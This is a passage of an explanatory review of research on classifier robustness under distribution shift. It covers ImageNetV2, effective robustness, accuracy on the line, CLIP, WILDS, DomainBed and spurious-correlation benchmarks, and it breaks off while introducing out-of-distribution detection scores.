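Recounting the same votes can't reveal this problem, so Engstrom and colleagues collected new votes from 40 workers per picture. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for ImageNet and 80.7% for ImageNetV2, whereas Recht and colleagues had measured 71% and 73%. Engstrom and colleagues also repeated the original matching with five votes per picture instead of ten, and the accuracy drop grew from 12 points to 14, as we would expect if noise in the votes caused part of it. After reweighting ImageNetV2 to match ImageNet's true selection frequencies, they estimated that only 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the average 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

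*The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) attributes a substantial part of the drop in accuracy to pictures with several valid labels, which are more common in ImageNetV2. If a photograph shows a desk with a keyboard and a mouse, and the official label is "mouse", a classifier that answers "keyboard" is marked wrong. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) describes an evaluation that found a smaller drop after accounting for models' uncertainty.

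So the original drop of 11 to 14 points greatly overstates how much accuracy models lose when researchers merely repeat a data collection. The models' errors on the harder pictures still count against them, because people were about equally accurate on both sets in an experiment that Taori and colleagues cite. The bias affects all models, so ImageNetV2 is still useful for comparing them.

### Effective robustness

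Recht and colleagues noticed that models kept nearly the same ranking on the new test set, and that a straight line described the relation between the two accuracies:

$$\text{acc}_{\text{new}} = 1.11\cdot\text{acc}_{\text{orig}} - 20.2\%$$

Better models therefore did better on the new pictures even when their designers had done nothing about robustness. To separate the two effects, Taori and colleagues defined effective robustness as accuracy under shift beyond what clean accuracy predicts. If β is the line fitted to ordinary models, then the effective robustness of a model *f* is

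$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_2(f)-\beta\big(\text{acc}_1(f)\big)$$

where acc₁ is its clean accuracy and acc₂ its accuracy on the shifted set. Suppose a model gets 75% on the original pictures. The line predicts 1.11 × 75 − 20.2, or about 63%, on ImageNetV2. If the model gets 63%, its effective robustness is zero, and if it gets 69%, its effective robustness is 6 points. A larger model with 80% and 68.6% is also exactly on the line. It beats the 63% model on the new pictures by more than five points, but only because it is a better classifier.

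A method can raise effective robustness by making a model worse. For example, if random guesses replace half the answers of the model with 75% clean accuracy and 63% shifted accuracy, its accuracies drop to about 37.5% and 31.5%. The line predicts only about 21% shifted accuracy for a model with 37.5% clean accuracy, so the damaged model has an effective robustness of about 10 points. Taori and colleagues therefore added a second measure, relative robustness, which is the change in shifted accuracy that a method produces. Here it is −31.5 points. A useful method has to score above zero on both measures.

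This problem showed up when Taori and colleagues also tested models on neighboring video frames, counting a model as correct only if it got the worst frame right. On one of these video sets, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but the ResNet-50s among them had an average relative robustness of −8.5. They were more consistent than expected from their clean accuracy, but still less accurate than ordinary models.

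### Which methods beat the line?

Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. They describe 78 as standard models, 86 as models with a robustness method, such as adversarial training or special data augmentation, and 30 as models trained on much more data. These three groups total only 194 models.

Among standard models, clean accuracy predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly, and on ObjectNet nearly as well. Most robustness methods didn't improve accuracy beyond this prediction. The main exceptions were models trained on more data, and their gains were small. EfficientNet-L2, trained using 300 million extra images, lost 7.5 points on ImageNetV2, compared with a predicted loss of 8.6. Extra data didn't always help, since a ResNet-101 trained on the same 300 million images had an effective robustness (accuracy relative to the prediction) of −0.23 points.

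They also tested whether robustness to synthetic shifts predicts robustness to natural ones. Among the non-standard models, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness on image corruptions and −0.05 with effective robustness to adversarial attacks. A few single corruptions, such as brightness and Gaussian blur, predicted natural robustness better than the average across corruptions did, but training on them didn't make models substantially more robust to natural shifts. If this held generally, it would weaken the claim that ImageNet-C scores identify classifiers suited to safety-critical uses.

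An early version of these results appeared in 2019, and in *The Many Faces of Robustness* Hendrycks and colleagues tested them against other explanations. One was texture bias, the idea that networks fail under shift because they rely on texture rather than shape, and another was that only clean accuracy matters. They also tested four claims about what helps: larger models, self-attention (layers that relate distant parts of a picture), diverse data augmentation, and pretraining on more data. Because they thought existing test sets changed many things at once, they built some, such as StreetView StoreFronts, that changed one thing at a time.

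The table gives their own simplified verdicts on where each method helped.

| Method | ImageNet-C | Real Blurry Images | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | DeepFashion Remixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger models | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Self-attention | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Diverse augmentation | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Pretraining | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |

On ImageNet-R, a ResNet-50 misclassified 63.9% of the renditions and 7.9% of ordinary pictures from the same classes. Training with both DeepAugment and AugMix lowered the error on renditions to 53.2% and left the error on ordinary pictures almost unchanged at 8.0%. This was good evidence that artificial augmentations can help with a natural shift. Every method that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on naturally blurred photographs, which Hendrycks and colleagues took as strong support for synthetic benchmarks.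 But they had only 1,000 blurred photographs, and blur is one of the shifts that ImageNet-C imitates directly.

None of the augmentation methods helped much when the shift was geographic. A ResNet-50 trained on North American storefronts misclassified 27.2% of new photographs from the same region and 56.7% of those from France. AugMix, the best of the methods, lowered the error on French storefronts only to 55.4%. The ResNet-50's error stayed below 29% on photographs from earlier years or an older camera. On DeepFashion Remixed, where the objects' size, visibility and viewpoint change, models' gains under shift were about as large as their ordinary scores predicted.

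The two teams disagreed less than their conclusions suggest. Taori and colleagues compared synthetic robustness mainly with robustness on ImageNetV2, whose photographs look much like ImageNet's. The strongest evidence in *The Many Faces of Robustness* comes from blurred pictures and from renditions, whose textures differ from those of photographs. DeepAugment and AugMix scramble textures, so it makes sense that they help when textures change. Mintun and colleagues found a similar pattern for artificial corruptions. In the 2020 version of their paper, Taori and colleagues confirmed an effective robustness of 11.2 points on ImageNet-R for a model trained with DeepAugment and AugMix. Models trained on more data reached up to 29.1 points.

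The conclusion about pretraining is the least certain. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K lowered the ResNet-50's error on renditions by only about one point, but pretraining on a billion Instagram pictures lowered a larger network's error from 57.5% to 24.2%. Hendrycks and colleagues discounted the Instagram result because that model may have been trained on similar renditions. That's reasonable for measuring how well a model handles unfamiliar pictures, but an engineer who only wants a classifier that recognizes cartoons would still choose the Instagram model.

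### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested how far the straight-line relation extends. They trained more than 3,000 models, from deep networks to older methods such as nearest neighbors and random forests, and measured each one's accuracy on in-distribution and shifted data.

Before fitting a line, Miller and colleagues transformed both axes with the probit function Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which maps accuracies between 0 and 100% onto the entire real line. Without this step, a straight line can predict impossible accuracies at the extremes. The line from Recht and colleagues, for example, predicts a negative accuracy for any model that scores below 18% on the original images.

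The table shows how well a line fitted the stretched accuracies. An R² of 1 means that clean accuracy predicts shifted accuracy perfectly.

| Training data | Shifted test data | R² |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a re-collected test set | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same pictures with simulated fog | 0.990 |
| Satellite images | Later years, worst region | 0.984 |
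| Wildlife photographs, pretrained models | New camera traps | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs, models trained from scratch | New camera traps | 0.536 |

Changing a model's size or settings, training it for longer, or giving it more data of the same kind moved it along the line but not above it. Even a model trained on 1% of CIFAR-10 was on the same line as models trained on the full dataset.

Recht and colleagues had offered a simple explanation for such lines. Suppose every picture has a difficulty, normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and every model has a skill *s*, and that a model classifies a picture of difficulty τ correctly with probability Φ(*s* − τ). Its accuracy on the whole test set then satisfies

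$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc})=\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}$$

If the new test set is harder on average but has the same spread, every model loses the same amount on the stretched scale. In percentage points, though, the loss depends on the model's starting accuracy. A shift that takes a model from 76% to 64% takes one at 60% to about 46% and one at 90% to about 82%. Better models lose fewer points, but their effective robustness is no higher. A shrinking gap between clean and shifted accuracy is therefore weak evidence of progress on robustness.

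Miller and colleagues also derived a line from a model of the data itself. There are two classes, and the pictures in each form a round cloud of points, centered at μ for one class and −μ for the other. The shift moves the centers, partly in a random direction, and widens or narrows the clouds. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to anything that a classifier learned from the training data, so it hardly affects how classifiers compare. The result is

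$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{shifted}})\approx\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{clean}})$$

where α is the factor by which the shift scales μ and γ the factor by which it scales the spread. If the centers move 30% closer together and the spread stays the same, a classifier at 90% falls to about 81.5%.

The derivation also implies that the line should fail if someone chooses the shift with knowledge of the models, as happened with ImageNet-A. The line can also fail if the shape of the clouds changes. Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10 pictures gave an R² of only 0.44, but shaping the noise to vary in the same directions as the pictures raised the R² to 0.93. Finally, the line can fail if a model was pretrained on data that contain information about the shift.

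The worst exception was a medical dataset of tissue slides, in which the shifted images came from a hospital absent from the training data. Models with 95% accuracy on slides from the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on slides from the new one. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that the relation can reverse when training data are noisy and contain many irrelevant features, so that models with higher in-distribution accuracy do worse under shift. Someone deploying a classifier therefore can't assume that the relation holds for their data.

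### Why CLIP departed from the line

In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, a model trained on 400 million images and their accompanying text from the web. CLIP was trained with a contrastive loss to represent each image close to its own caption and far from the captions of other images. It can then match a picture to phrases such as "a photo of a goldfish" without any training on ImageNet's labels, which is called zero-shot classification.

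Most ImageNet models lose about 12 points on ImageNetV2, while CLIP models lose about 6. Engstrom and colleagues attributed about 8 points of the usual drop to harder pictures. CLIP's entire drop is smaller than that, which suggests that it loses less accuracy on harder pictures. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) write in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* that no earlier algorithmic technique had improved robustness on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet, despite years of research.

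CLIP differs from an ordinary classifier in several ways, and Fang and colleagues tested five possible causes of its robustness.

1. The size of the training set. Taori, Miller and their colleagues had already shown that using a random part of the training set lowers accuracy but keeps models on the line, so Fang and colleagues ruled out size alone.

2. Learning from captions. They recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet pictures. They then trained one network on the pictures and captions, as CLIP does, and another on the same pictures with ordinary class labels. The two followed the same line, and neither came close to CLIP's robustness.

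3. The phrases used for classification. They tried more than a hundred variations, including random words around the class name. Some raised effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy, and mixing in random guesses would have had the same effect.

4. The contrastive loss. Networks that had pretrained on ImageNet with various contrastive methods showed little or no effective robustness.

5. Which pictures the model trains on. They used about 15 million captioned pictures from Flickr, a collection on which CLIP training was known to give more robust models than ImageNet. They took a network trained on the pictures alone and fine-tuned it on the 11% whose title or description contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class. It reached 35.7% on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% under shift, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on all the pictures and captions. The two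 had similar effective robustness.

Fang and colleagues concluded that the training images account for almost all of CLIP's robustness. Language helps indirectly, because captions let engineers train on varied images from the web without paying anyone to label them consistently.

The experiments on captions are convincing because they compare networks trained on the same images. The evidence about the images themselves is less complete. OpenAI's 400 million images are proprietary, so Fang and colleagues couldn't train an ordinary classifier on them, and the models they did train were much less accurate than CLIP. They describe the web images as more diverse but didn't measure which kind of diversity matters. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still calls the cause of CLIP's robustness an open question.

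CLIP's training images may well include sketches and cartoons, so it is also unclear how far ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R test it on unfamiliar kinds of images. The same doubt applies to the Instagram model's results. This is less of a problem for ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, which consist of ordinary photographs of objects.

Fine-tuning can undo some of the gain. Fang and colleagues cite an experiment in which effective robustness fell almost steadily as researchers fine-tuned a pretrained model, even though its accuracy rose. Miller and colleagues found that networks pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 returned to the line for models trained only on CIFAR-10. An engineer who adapts a broadly trained model to one hospital's scans may therefore make it more accurate there but lose some of its robustness elsewhere.

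In 2020, Taori and colleagues expected that robustness on real data would need both new algorithms and a better understanding of training data. CLIP did use a new training method, but if Fang and colleagues are right, the method improved robustness mainly by making it possible to train on a different set of images.

### Studies of newer models

The link between clean and shifted accuracy still appears in newer tests. *CNS-Bench* (2025), which tests image classifiers under gradually increasing shifts, again finds that larger models lose less accuracy. But after it controls for clean accuracy, the number of parameters explains none of the remaining difference. This supports Taori and colleagues over the "larger models" hypothesis, at least if we count only robustness beyond what clean accuracy predicts. Among models with the same training data and similar numbers of parameters, architecture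 did affect the size of the drop.

There is less evidence on models that answer questions about pictures. Most robustness tests for them corrupt the images, as ImageNet-C does. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) argues that such tests examine perception rather than reasoning, and adds meaningful but misleading content to the pictures to see whether it disrupts a model's reasoning. Earlier tests of CLIP and related models had mostly used variants of ImageNet, so *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) tests CLIP, versions of CLIP modified for robustness, SigLIP 2 and BLIP-2 on naturally occurring hard cases and on tasks other than classification.

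Most benchmarks for vision-language models still consist of everyday photographs and generic questions, according to the survey *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026). A model that does well on these may do much worse on medical images, charts or screenshots. Users can also word the same question in many ways, a kind of shift that ImageNet classifiers don't face and that current benchmarks rarely test.

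## What did WILDS show about shifts taken from real uses?

The natural test sets for ImageNet classifiers change the pictures, but the task remains artificial. Many other studies at the time used recolored handwritten digits, or trained models on cartoons and tested them on photographs. Koh and colleagues thought such datasets were good for controlled experiments but unlike the shifts that arise in deployment. Each of the ten datasets they adapted for WILDS had to meet three conditions. The shift had to make ordinary models perform much worse. The train-test split and the performance metric had to make sense to experts in the field. The training data had to come from several sources, with each example labeled by source, so that a method could learn from the differences between them.

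Because of the first condition, we can't use WILDS to estimate how often real shifts harm performance. Koh and colleagues left out several datasets where the drop was modest, such as Yelp reviews split by user or by year. They also studied New York police records of pedestrian stops, where the task was to predict whether a person stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon had one. Accuracy differed greatly between racial groups and between places. But models trained only on the groups with the worst results did no better on them, so distribution shift was not the cause. The records for those groups may be noisier, possibly because of biased policing.

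### New domains and changed proportions

WILDS gives each example a domain *d*, such as the hospital that a slide came from. Let $P_d$ be the distribution of the data from domain *d*. The training and test data are then two mixtures of the same kind:

$$P^{\text{train}}=\sum_d q_d^{\text{train}}P_d\qquad\qquad P^{\text{test}}=\sum_d q_d^{\text{test}}P_d$$

The weights *q* are each domain's share of the data. In domain generalization, the test domains have zero weight in training, as when a hospital uses a model trained on other hospitals' slides. In subpopulation shift, every test domain also occurs in training, but in a different proportion.

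In subpopulation shift, nobody knows the future proportions of the groups, so researchers usually score a model by its result on its worst domain. A model that errs on 5% of group A and 40% of group B has an overall error rate of 8.5% if B makes up a tenth of the data and 22.5% if B makes up half. No mixture of the two can push the rate above 40%, so the worst-domain score is a guarantee for every mixture of the known groups, but not for data that includes new groups.

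### The ten datasets

The scores in the table come from ordinary training, and higher is better throughout.

| Dataset | Task | What shifts | Measure | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam2020 | Name the animal in a camera-trap photo | New cameras | Macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Camelyon17 | Spot tumor tissue | New hospital | Accuracy | 93.2 | 70.3 |
| RxRx1 | Identify the genetic treatment that cells received | New experimental batches | Accuracy | 39.8 | 29.9 |
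| OGB-MolPCBA | Predict lab results for a molecule | New molecular structures | Average precision | 34.4 | 27.2 |
| GlobalWheat | Find wheat heads in field photos | New countries | Accuracy, averaged over photo sessions | 63.3 | 49.6 |
| CivilComments | Flag toxic comments | Identity group mentioned | Worst-group accuracy | 92.2 | 56.0 |
| FMoW | Classify land use from satellite images | Later years, regions | Worst-region accuracy | 48.6 | 32.3 |
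| PovertyMap | Estimate wealth from satellite images | New countries, urban or rural | Correlation with surveys, worse of urban and rural | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Amazon | Predict a review's star rating | New reviewers | Accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile | 71.9 | 53.8 |
| Py150 | Complete Python code | New code repositories | Accuracy on class and method names | 75.4 | 67.9 |

Macro F1 averages a score over all species, so a rare animal counts as much as a common one.

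In-distribution performance is hard to measure because some domains are more difficult than others. Wheat grows more densely in some regions, and dense wheat is harder to count, so a model could do worse in a new country even if it had trained there. For four datasets (RxRx1, GlobalWheat, FMoW and PovertyMap), Koh and colleagues therefore trained a second model on a mixture that included the test domains and compared both models on the same test data. The second model did much better, so the drop comes from the shift and not from harder examples. This comparison requires many labeled examples from the test domains. For the other six datasets, they used simpler comparisons, so the gap may partly reflect differences in difficulty.

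Shifts can also compound. On FMoW, accuracy was about equal across regions on images from the training years, and a gap between regions appeared only on later images.

### Tumors at a new hospital

Camelyon17 contains about 456,000 small patches of lymph-node slides from breast cancer patients at five hospitals. The model has to decide whether a patch contains tumor tissue. Half the patches do, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Hospitals differ in their patients, their scanners and above all in how they stain the tissue. A slightly pinker stain that a pathologist can ignore may change a network's prediction.

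The network got 93.2% accuracy on new patches from the training hospitals and 70.3% on patches from a hospital it had no data from. Camelyon17 is one of the six datasets without the stricter comparison, so the new hospital's slides could be inherently harder to classify. But Miller and colleagues found that some models reach 95% on them, so they can't be very hard.

When Koh and colleagues repeated the training with the same recipe, accuracy at the new hospital varied widely around the average, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points. A hospital that buys one trained copy could get one that is better or worse than average, and it couldn't tell which from the recipe. The variation also makes it hard to prove that a new method helps, because a gain of three or four points may be chance.

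### Toxic comments and the groups they mention

CivilComments has 448,000 comments on online articles, and people rated each one as toxic or not. Earlier work had found that classifiers learn to associate mentions of certain groups with toxicity. For example, comments that mention gay people may be abusive more often than other comments, so a classifier can lower its training loss by treating the word "gay" as a sign of toxicity. It then flags harmless comments that contain the word.

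The dataset marks whether a comment mentions any of eight identities: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White. For each identity, Koh and colleagues computed the share of toxic comments that the classifier caught and the share of harmless ones that it let through. The lowest of these 16 numbers is the score. Ordinary training gave 92.2% accuracy on average and 56.0% on the worst group, compared with about 50% on every group for random guessing.

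Ordinary training puts little weight on fixing this, because it minimizes average error. Suppose a classifier errs on 4% of the comments in a majority that makes up 95% of the data, and on 44% of the rest. Its average error is 6%. Improving the majority by half a point lowers the average more than improving the minority by nine points does. Still, the 36-point gap is between an average and the lowest of 16 accuracies, and the lowest would be below the average even without a shift. Some groups' comments may also be harder to judge, as with the police records.

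### Methods that use the domain labels

Koh and colleagues compared ordinary training, which pools all the examples regardless of where they came from, with three methods that use the domain labels.

CORAL adds a penalty that grows with the differences $\mu_a-\mu_b$ and $C_a-C_b$ for each pair of domains, where $\mu_a$ and $C_a$ are the mean and covariance of the network's last-layer features in domain *a*. The network should then produce features with similar statistics for two hospitals that use different stains. This can remove useful information if the hospitals also differ in other ways, for example because one treats sicker patients.

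Invariant risk minimization (IRM) looks for features whose relation to the label is the same in every domain. It adds a penalty when the best final classifier on top of the features differs between domains. Suppose a pink tint accompanies tumors in 90% of cases at one hospital and 60% at another, while cell shape is equally informative at both. The best classifier would weight the tint differently at each hospital, so IRM discourages the network from using it. If the tint were equally informative at all the training hospitals, the penalty would not discourage its use.

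Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, replaces the average loss with the loss on the worst domain:

$$\min_f\ \max_{d}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_d}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big]$$

In practice, training gives more weight to whichever domain currently has the highest loss.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam2020 | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
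| Camelyon17 | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| RxRx1 | 29.9 | 28.4 | 8.2 | 23.0 |
| OGB-MolPCBA | 27.2 | 17.9 | 15.6 | 22.4 |
| GlobalWheat | 51.2 | – | – | 47.9 |
| CivilComments | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 70.0 |
| FMoW | 32.3 | 31.7 | 30.0 | 30.8 |
| PovertyMap | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Amazon | 53.8 | 52.9 | 52.4 | 53.3 |
| Py150 | 67.9 | 65.9 | 64.3 | 65.9 |

(GlobalWheat's ordinary score differs from the earlier table because the test sets differ slightly.)

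Group DRO, CORAL and IRM clearly beat ordinary training only on CivilComments. That dataset is the only pure case of subpopulation shift, the problem group DRO was designed for. CORAL and IRM improved there as a side effect, because Koh and colleagues' versions sampled the minority groups more often. On the other nine datasets, the three methods mostly did worse than ordinary training, and IRM's score on RxRx1 was less than a third of ordinary training's. Koh and colleagues were hopeful about later methods, partly because WILDS has many more domains to learn from than older datasets.

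### DomainBed and the choice of settings

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) had already found much the same thing on older image datasets in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. They built DomainBed, a collection of seven datasets and nine training methods, to compare the methods under equal conditions. Ordinary training, done carefully, beat the best published results they compared it with. On PACS, a dataset of photos, art paintings, cartoons and sketches, it reached 85.7% accuracy, against an earlier best of 84.5%. They attributed this to a larger network, strong data augmentation and careful tuning, and said that other methods might also benefit from these changes.

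Their main contribution concerns how researchers choose settings. Every method has some, such as the strength of the CORAL penalty, and someone has to pick the values. Normally one tries several and keeps the version that does best on held-out data from the test distribution. In domain generalization that data is off limits. Many papers didn't say how they had chosen, which left open the possibility that they had used the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argued that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete, and they compared three rules:

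- keep the version that does best on held-out data from the training domains;
- leave out one training domain at a time, test on it, and keep the settings with the best average;
- keep the version that does best on data from the test domain itself, which they called an oracle and did not consider a valid way to run a benchmark.

They tried 20 settings for each method and test domain and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. The table gives average accuracy over the seven datasets.

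| Rule | Ordinary training | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training domains | 67.0 | 67.2 | 66.0 | 65.5 |
| Leave one domain out | 63.8 | 63.9 | 62.9 | 61.8 |
| Oracle | 68.9 | 69.1 | 69.2 | 68.4 |

None of the eight special methods beat ordinary training by more than a point on average under any of the rules. The choice of rule mattered more than the choice of method, most clearly on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose color is related to the label in a way that changes between domains. The paper that introduced IRM had used it as a test case. IRM got 51.8% and ordinary training 52.0% when settings were chosen on the training domains, but 70.2% and 58.5% with the oracle. So IRM can learn to ignore the color, but identifying which version has done so requires data from the test domain.

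The two groups disagree about which domains to use when choosing a model's settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz got better results with familiar domains, while Koh and colleagues found that a separate set of unfamiliar domains worked as well or better. Koh and colleagues suggest that this is because WILDS has many similar domains, such as hundreds of cameras, while DomainBed has a few very different ones. A model's performance on cartoons left out of training is a poor guide to how it will do on sketches.

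Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also doubted that their own datasets were realistic, because anyone who needed to classify cartoons would collect a few labeled cartoons. They proposed medical images from different hospitals as a more realistic test, which Camelyon17 supplies. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) adds that the DomainBed protocol leaves the role of pretrained weights unsettled, even though a test domain is supposed to be new to the model. In *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (2022), Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues object that one can't tell why a method fails from a single accuracy figure, so they split the error into components.

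Hospitals usually have their own slides even when they lack labels for them. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, the 2021 sequel to WILDS, therefore added unlabeled data to eight of the ten datasets. CORAL was originally designed for this setting. The sequel also tested methods that train a network on its own predictions and methods that pretrain it on the unlabeled examples, but these also had limited success.

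### Do these benchmarks test for shortcuts?

The special methods may have failed because they don't work, or because the datasets don't contain the problem they were meant to solve. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue for the second explanation. Methods such as IRM try to stop a model from using spurious correlations, which are patterns that help on the training data but break elsewhere. A test can show whether a model uses these correlations only if they break in the test data.

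*Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an account of the work from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, describes a model that researchers trained to recognize a collapsed lung on X-rays. The model learned to use chest tubes as a cue, but doctors insert those after diagnosis.

An example with invented numbers shows how a benchmark could miss this. Half the X-rays show a collapsed lung. At the training hospital, 90% of those patients have a tube, against 5% of the others. A model that looks only for the tube is right 92.5% of the time, and a model that examines the lung is right 85% of the time. At a second hospital, 85% of the patients with a collapsed lung have a tube, and still 5% of the others. The tube model's accuracy falls to 90%, but it still scores higher than the lung model, which stays at 85%, even though it is the worse diagnostic tool. In an emergency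 room where nobody has been treated yet, there are no tubes, and the tube model misses every collapsed lung.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues call a benchmark like the second hospital misspecified. They derived the conditions under which a shift exposes a model's reliance on spurious features. An earlier workshop paper from the same project, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, explains that, roughly, the spurious correlation has to reverse in the test data or become much weaker. When it does, the "accuracy on the line" pattern that Miller and colleagues found to be widespread disappears, so a benchmark that shows the pattern is suspect. Salaudeen and colleagues audited leading datasets, including image datasets from DomainBed and WILDS, and found that most show it.

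They recommend favoring datasets without it. New ones could come from natural interventions such as a pandemic, which abruptly changes who comes to a hospital and why. According to Stanford HAI, they also advise against choosing models by tests that don't reflect the intended use, and against averaging results over several datasets, since the average can hide the result from one informative dataset among uninformative ones.

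I think the criticism applies more to how researchers used WILDS than to what its makers claimed. Koh and colleagues wanted to collect realistic shifts that lower performance, and a realistic shift may well leave most shortcuts intact. If the model will be used in the second hospital, its 90% there is the right figure. The mistake is to conclude from that figure that the model would also be safe in the emergency room.

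### Subsets where better models do worse

A benchmark can show accuracy on the line overall and still contain many examples on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy tend to do worse under shift. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched for such examples in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which test examples each model got right. An optimization procedure, OODSelect, then picked the subset of a given size on which in-distribution accuracy had the most negative correlation with accuracy under shift. They used one group of models to find the subset and another to check it.

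On chest X-rays from a hospital system absent from training, the correlation across models was 0.86 over all 71,433 images. On a subset of 55,000, about three quarters of the images, it was −0.60, so models that looked better by the usual test tended to do worse there. That subset had more patients with certain conditions of the lung lining. In WILDS, the largest subsets with a correlation of −0.3 or lower made up about half of the CivilComments test set, and about 25% and 40% of the slides from two Camelyon17 hospitals.

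A correlation of −0.3 is weak and accounts for only 9% of the variation between models. The procedure also searches for the pattern it reports. However, random subsets kept the strong positive correlation, and the search found the pattern in a much smaller share of some datasets, such as 6% of PACS. Wrong labels could produce the same pattern, because a better model gives the true answer more often and is marked wrong for it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues reply that the examples models most often get wrong have a correlation near zero, which makes wrong labels a less likely explanation but doesn't rule them out.

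### WILDS in 2025 and 2026

The 2021 scores come from networks that are small by today's standards, such as ResNets, DenseNets and the language model DistilBERT. They are a poor guide to how the largest current models would score, and it is unclear how far those models have closed the gaps. The findings on methods that use domain labels have changed less. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues cite several studies in which none of these methods consistently beat ordinary training on DomainBed or WILDS.

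Researchers now often use single datasets from WILDS. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) uses CivilComments, still with worst-group accuracy as the main measure, group DRO as a competing method and BERT, a language model from 2018, as the network. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why such methods do well on only some datasets. They suit datasets with a simple, strongly shifting cue, such as the background in a picture of a bird, and may fail when the shift is subtle and spread over many features, as in DomainBed.

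*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) criticizes CivilComments as narrow because it covers one task and a few misleading cues that researchers know in advance. The best vision-language model scored 37.9% on the paper's broader set of cues. Large pretrained models raise another problem for the older datasets. When Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues tested vision-language models without further training, the reversed correlations disappeared, and the correlation on Camelyon17 was 1.00. They warn against interpreting this as robustness. The models were not trained specifically on either side of the split, so both may be equally unfamiliar to them, or equally familiar, since the datasets are public.

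People who deploy a model also want to estimate how much accuracy it has lost before anyone labels the new data, a hope Amodei and colleagues expressed in 2016. *ODP-Bench* (2025) tested ten methods for doing this on 29 shifted datasets. The methods worked on synthetic corruptions, which most earlier papers had used to evaluate them, but did not work well on natural shifts.

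## How is out-of-distribution detection tested, and can the scores be trusted?

ImageNet-C, ImageNet-A and WILDS test a classifier on inputs that it should label correctly. Tests of OOD detection add inputs that it should refuse to label, such as a *T. rex* when the list of classes has no *T. rex*. Hendrycks and Gimpel set the pattern for these tests in 2016:

1. Choose a familiar dataset and train a classifier on it. A common choice is CIFAR-10, which has small pictures in ten classes such as airplane and truck.
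2. Choose an unfamiliar dataset that has none of those classes, such as photographs of scenes.
3. Compute an anomaly score for every test input from both datasets.
4. Measure how well the scores separate the two.

### Five ways to compute an anomaly score

An example with invented numbers shows how the scores differ. A classifier is trained to recognize dogs, cats and trucks. For a photo of a dog, its last layer produces the raw numbers 12 for dog, 8 for cat and 0 for truck. For a photo of a bicycle, it produces 1 for dog, 1 for cat and 7 for truck.

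The maximum softmax baseline uses the classifier's confidence, which here is 98.2% for the dog and 99.5% for the bicycle, so the bicycle looks more familiar. The dog somewhat resembles a cat, so some of the probability goes to the cat class, while no other class comes close for the bicycle.

ODIN makes two changes to the baseline. Liang, Li and Srikant proposed it in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017). The first change divides the raw numbers by a temperature *T* before the softmax:

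$$p_k(x;T)=\frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

With *T* = 10, the top probability is 50.7% for the dog and 47.7% for the bicycle, which reverses their order. A high temperature reduces the influence of the second-highest number, so the score depends more on how far the top number is above the average of all the numbers.

The second change alters the picture itself. ODIN computes how each pixel affects the top probability, moves every pixel a small step ε in the direction that raises it, and runs the classifier again on the altered picture:

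$$\tilde{x}=x+\varepsilon\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \log p_{\max}(x;T)\big)$$

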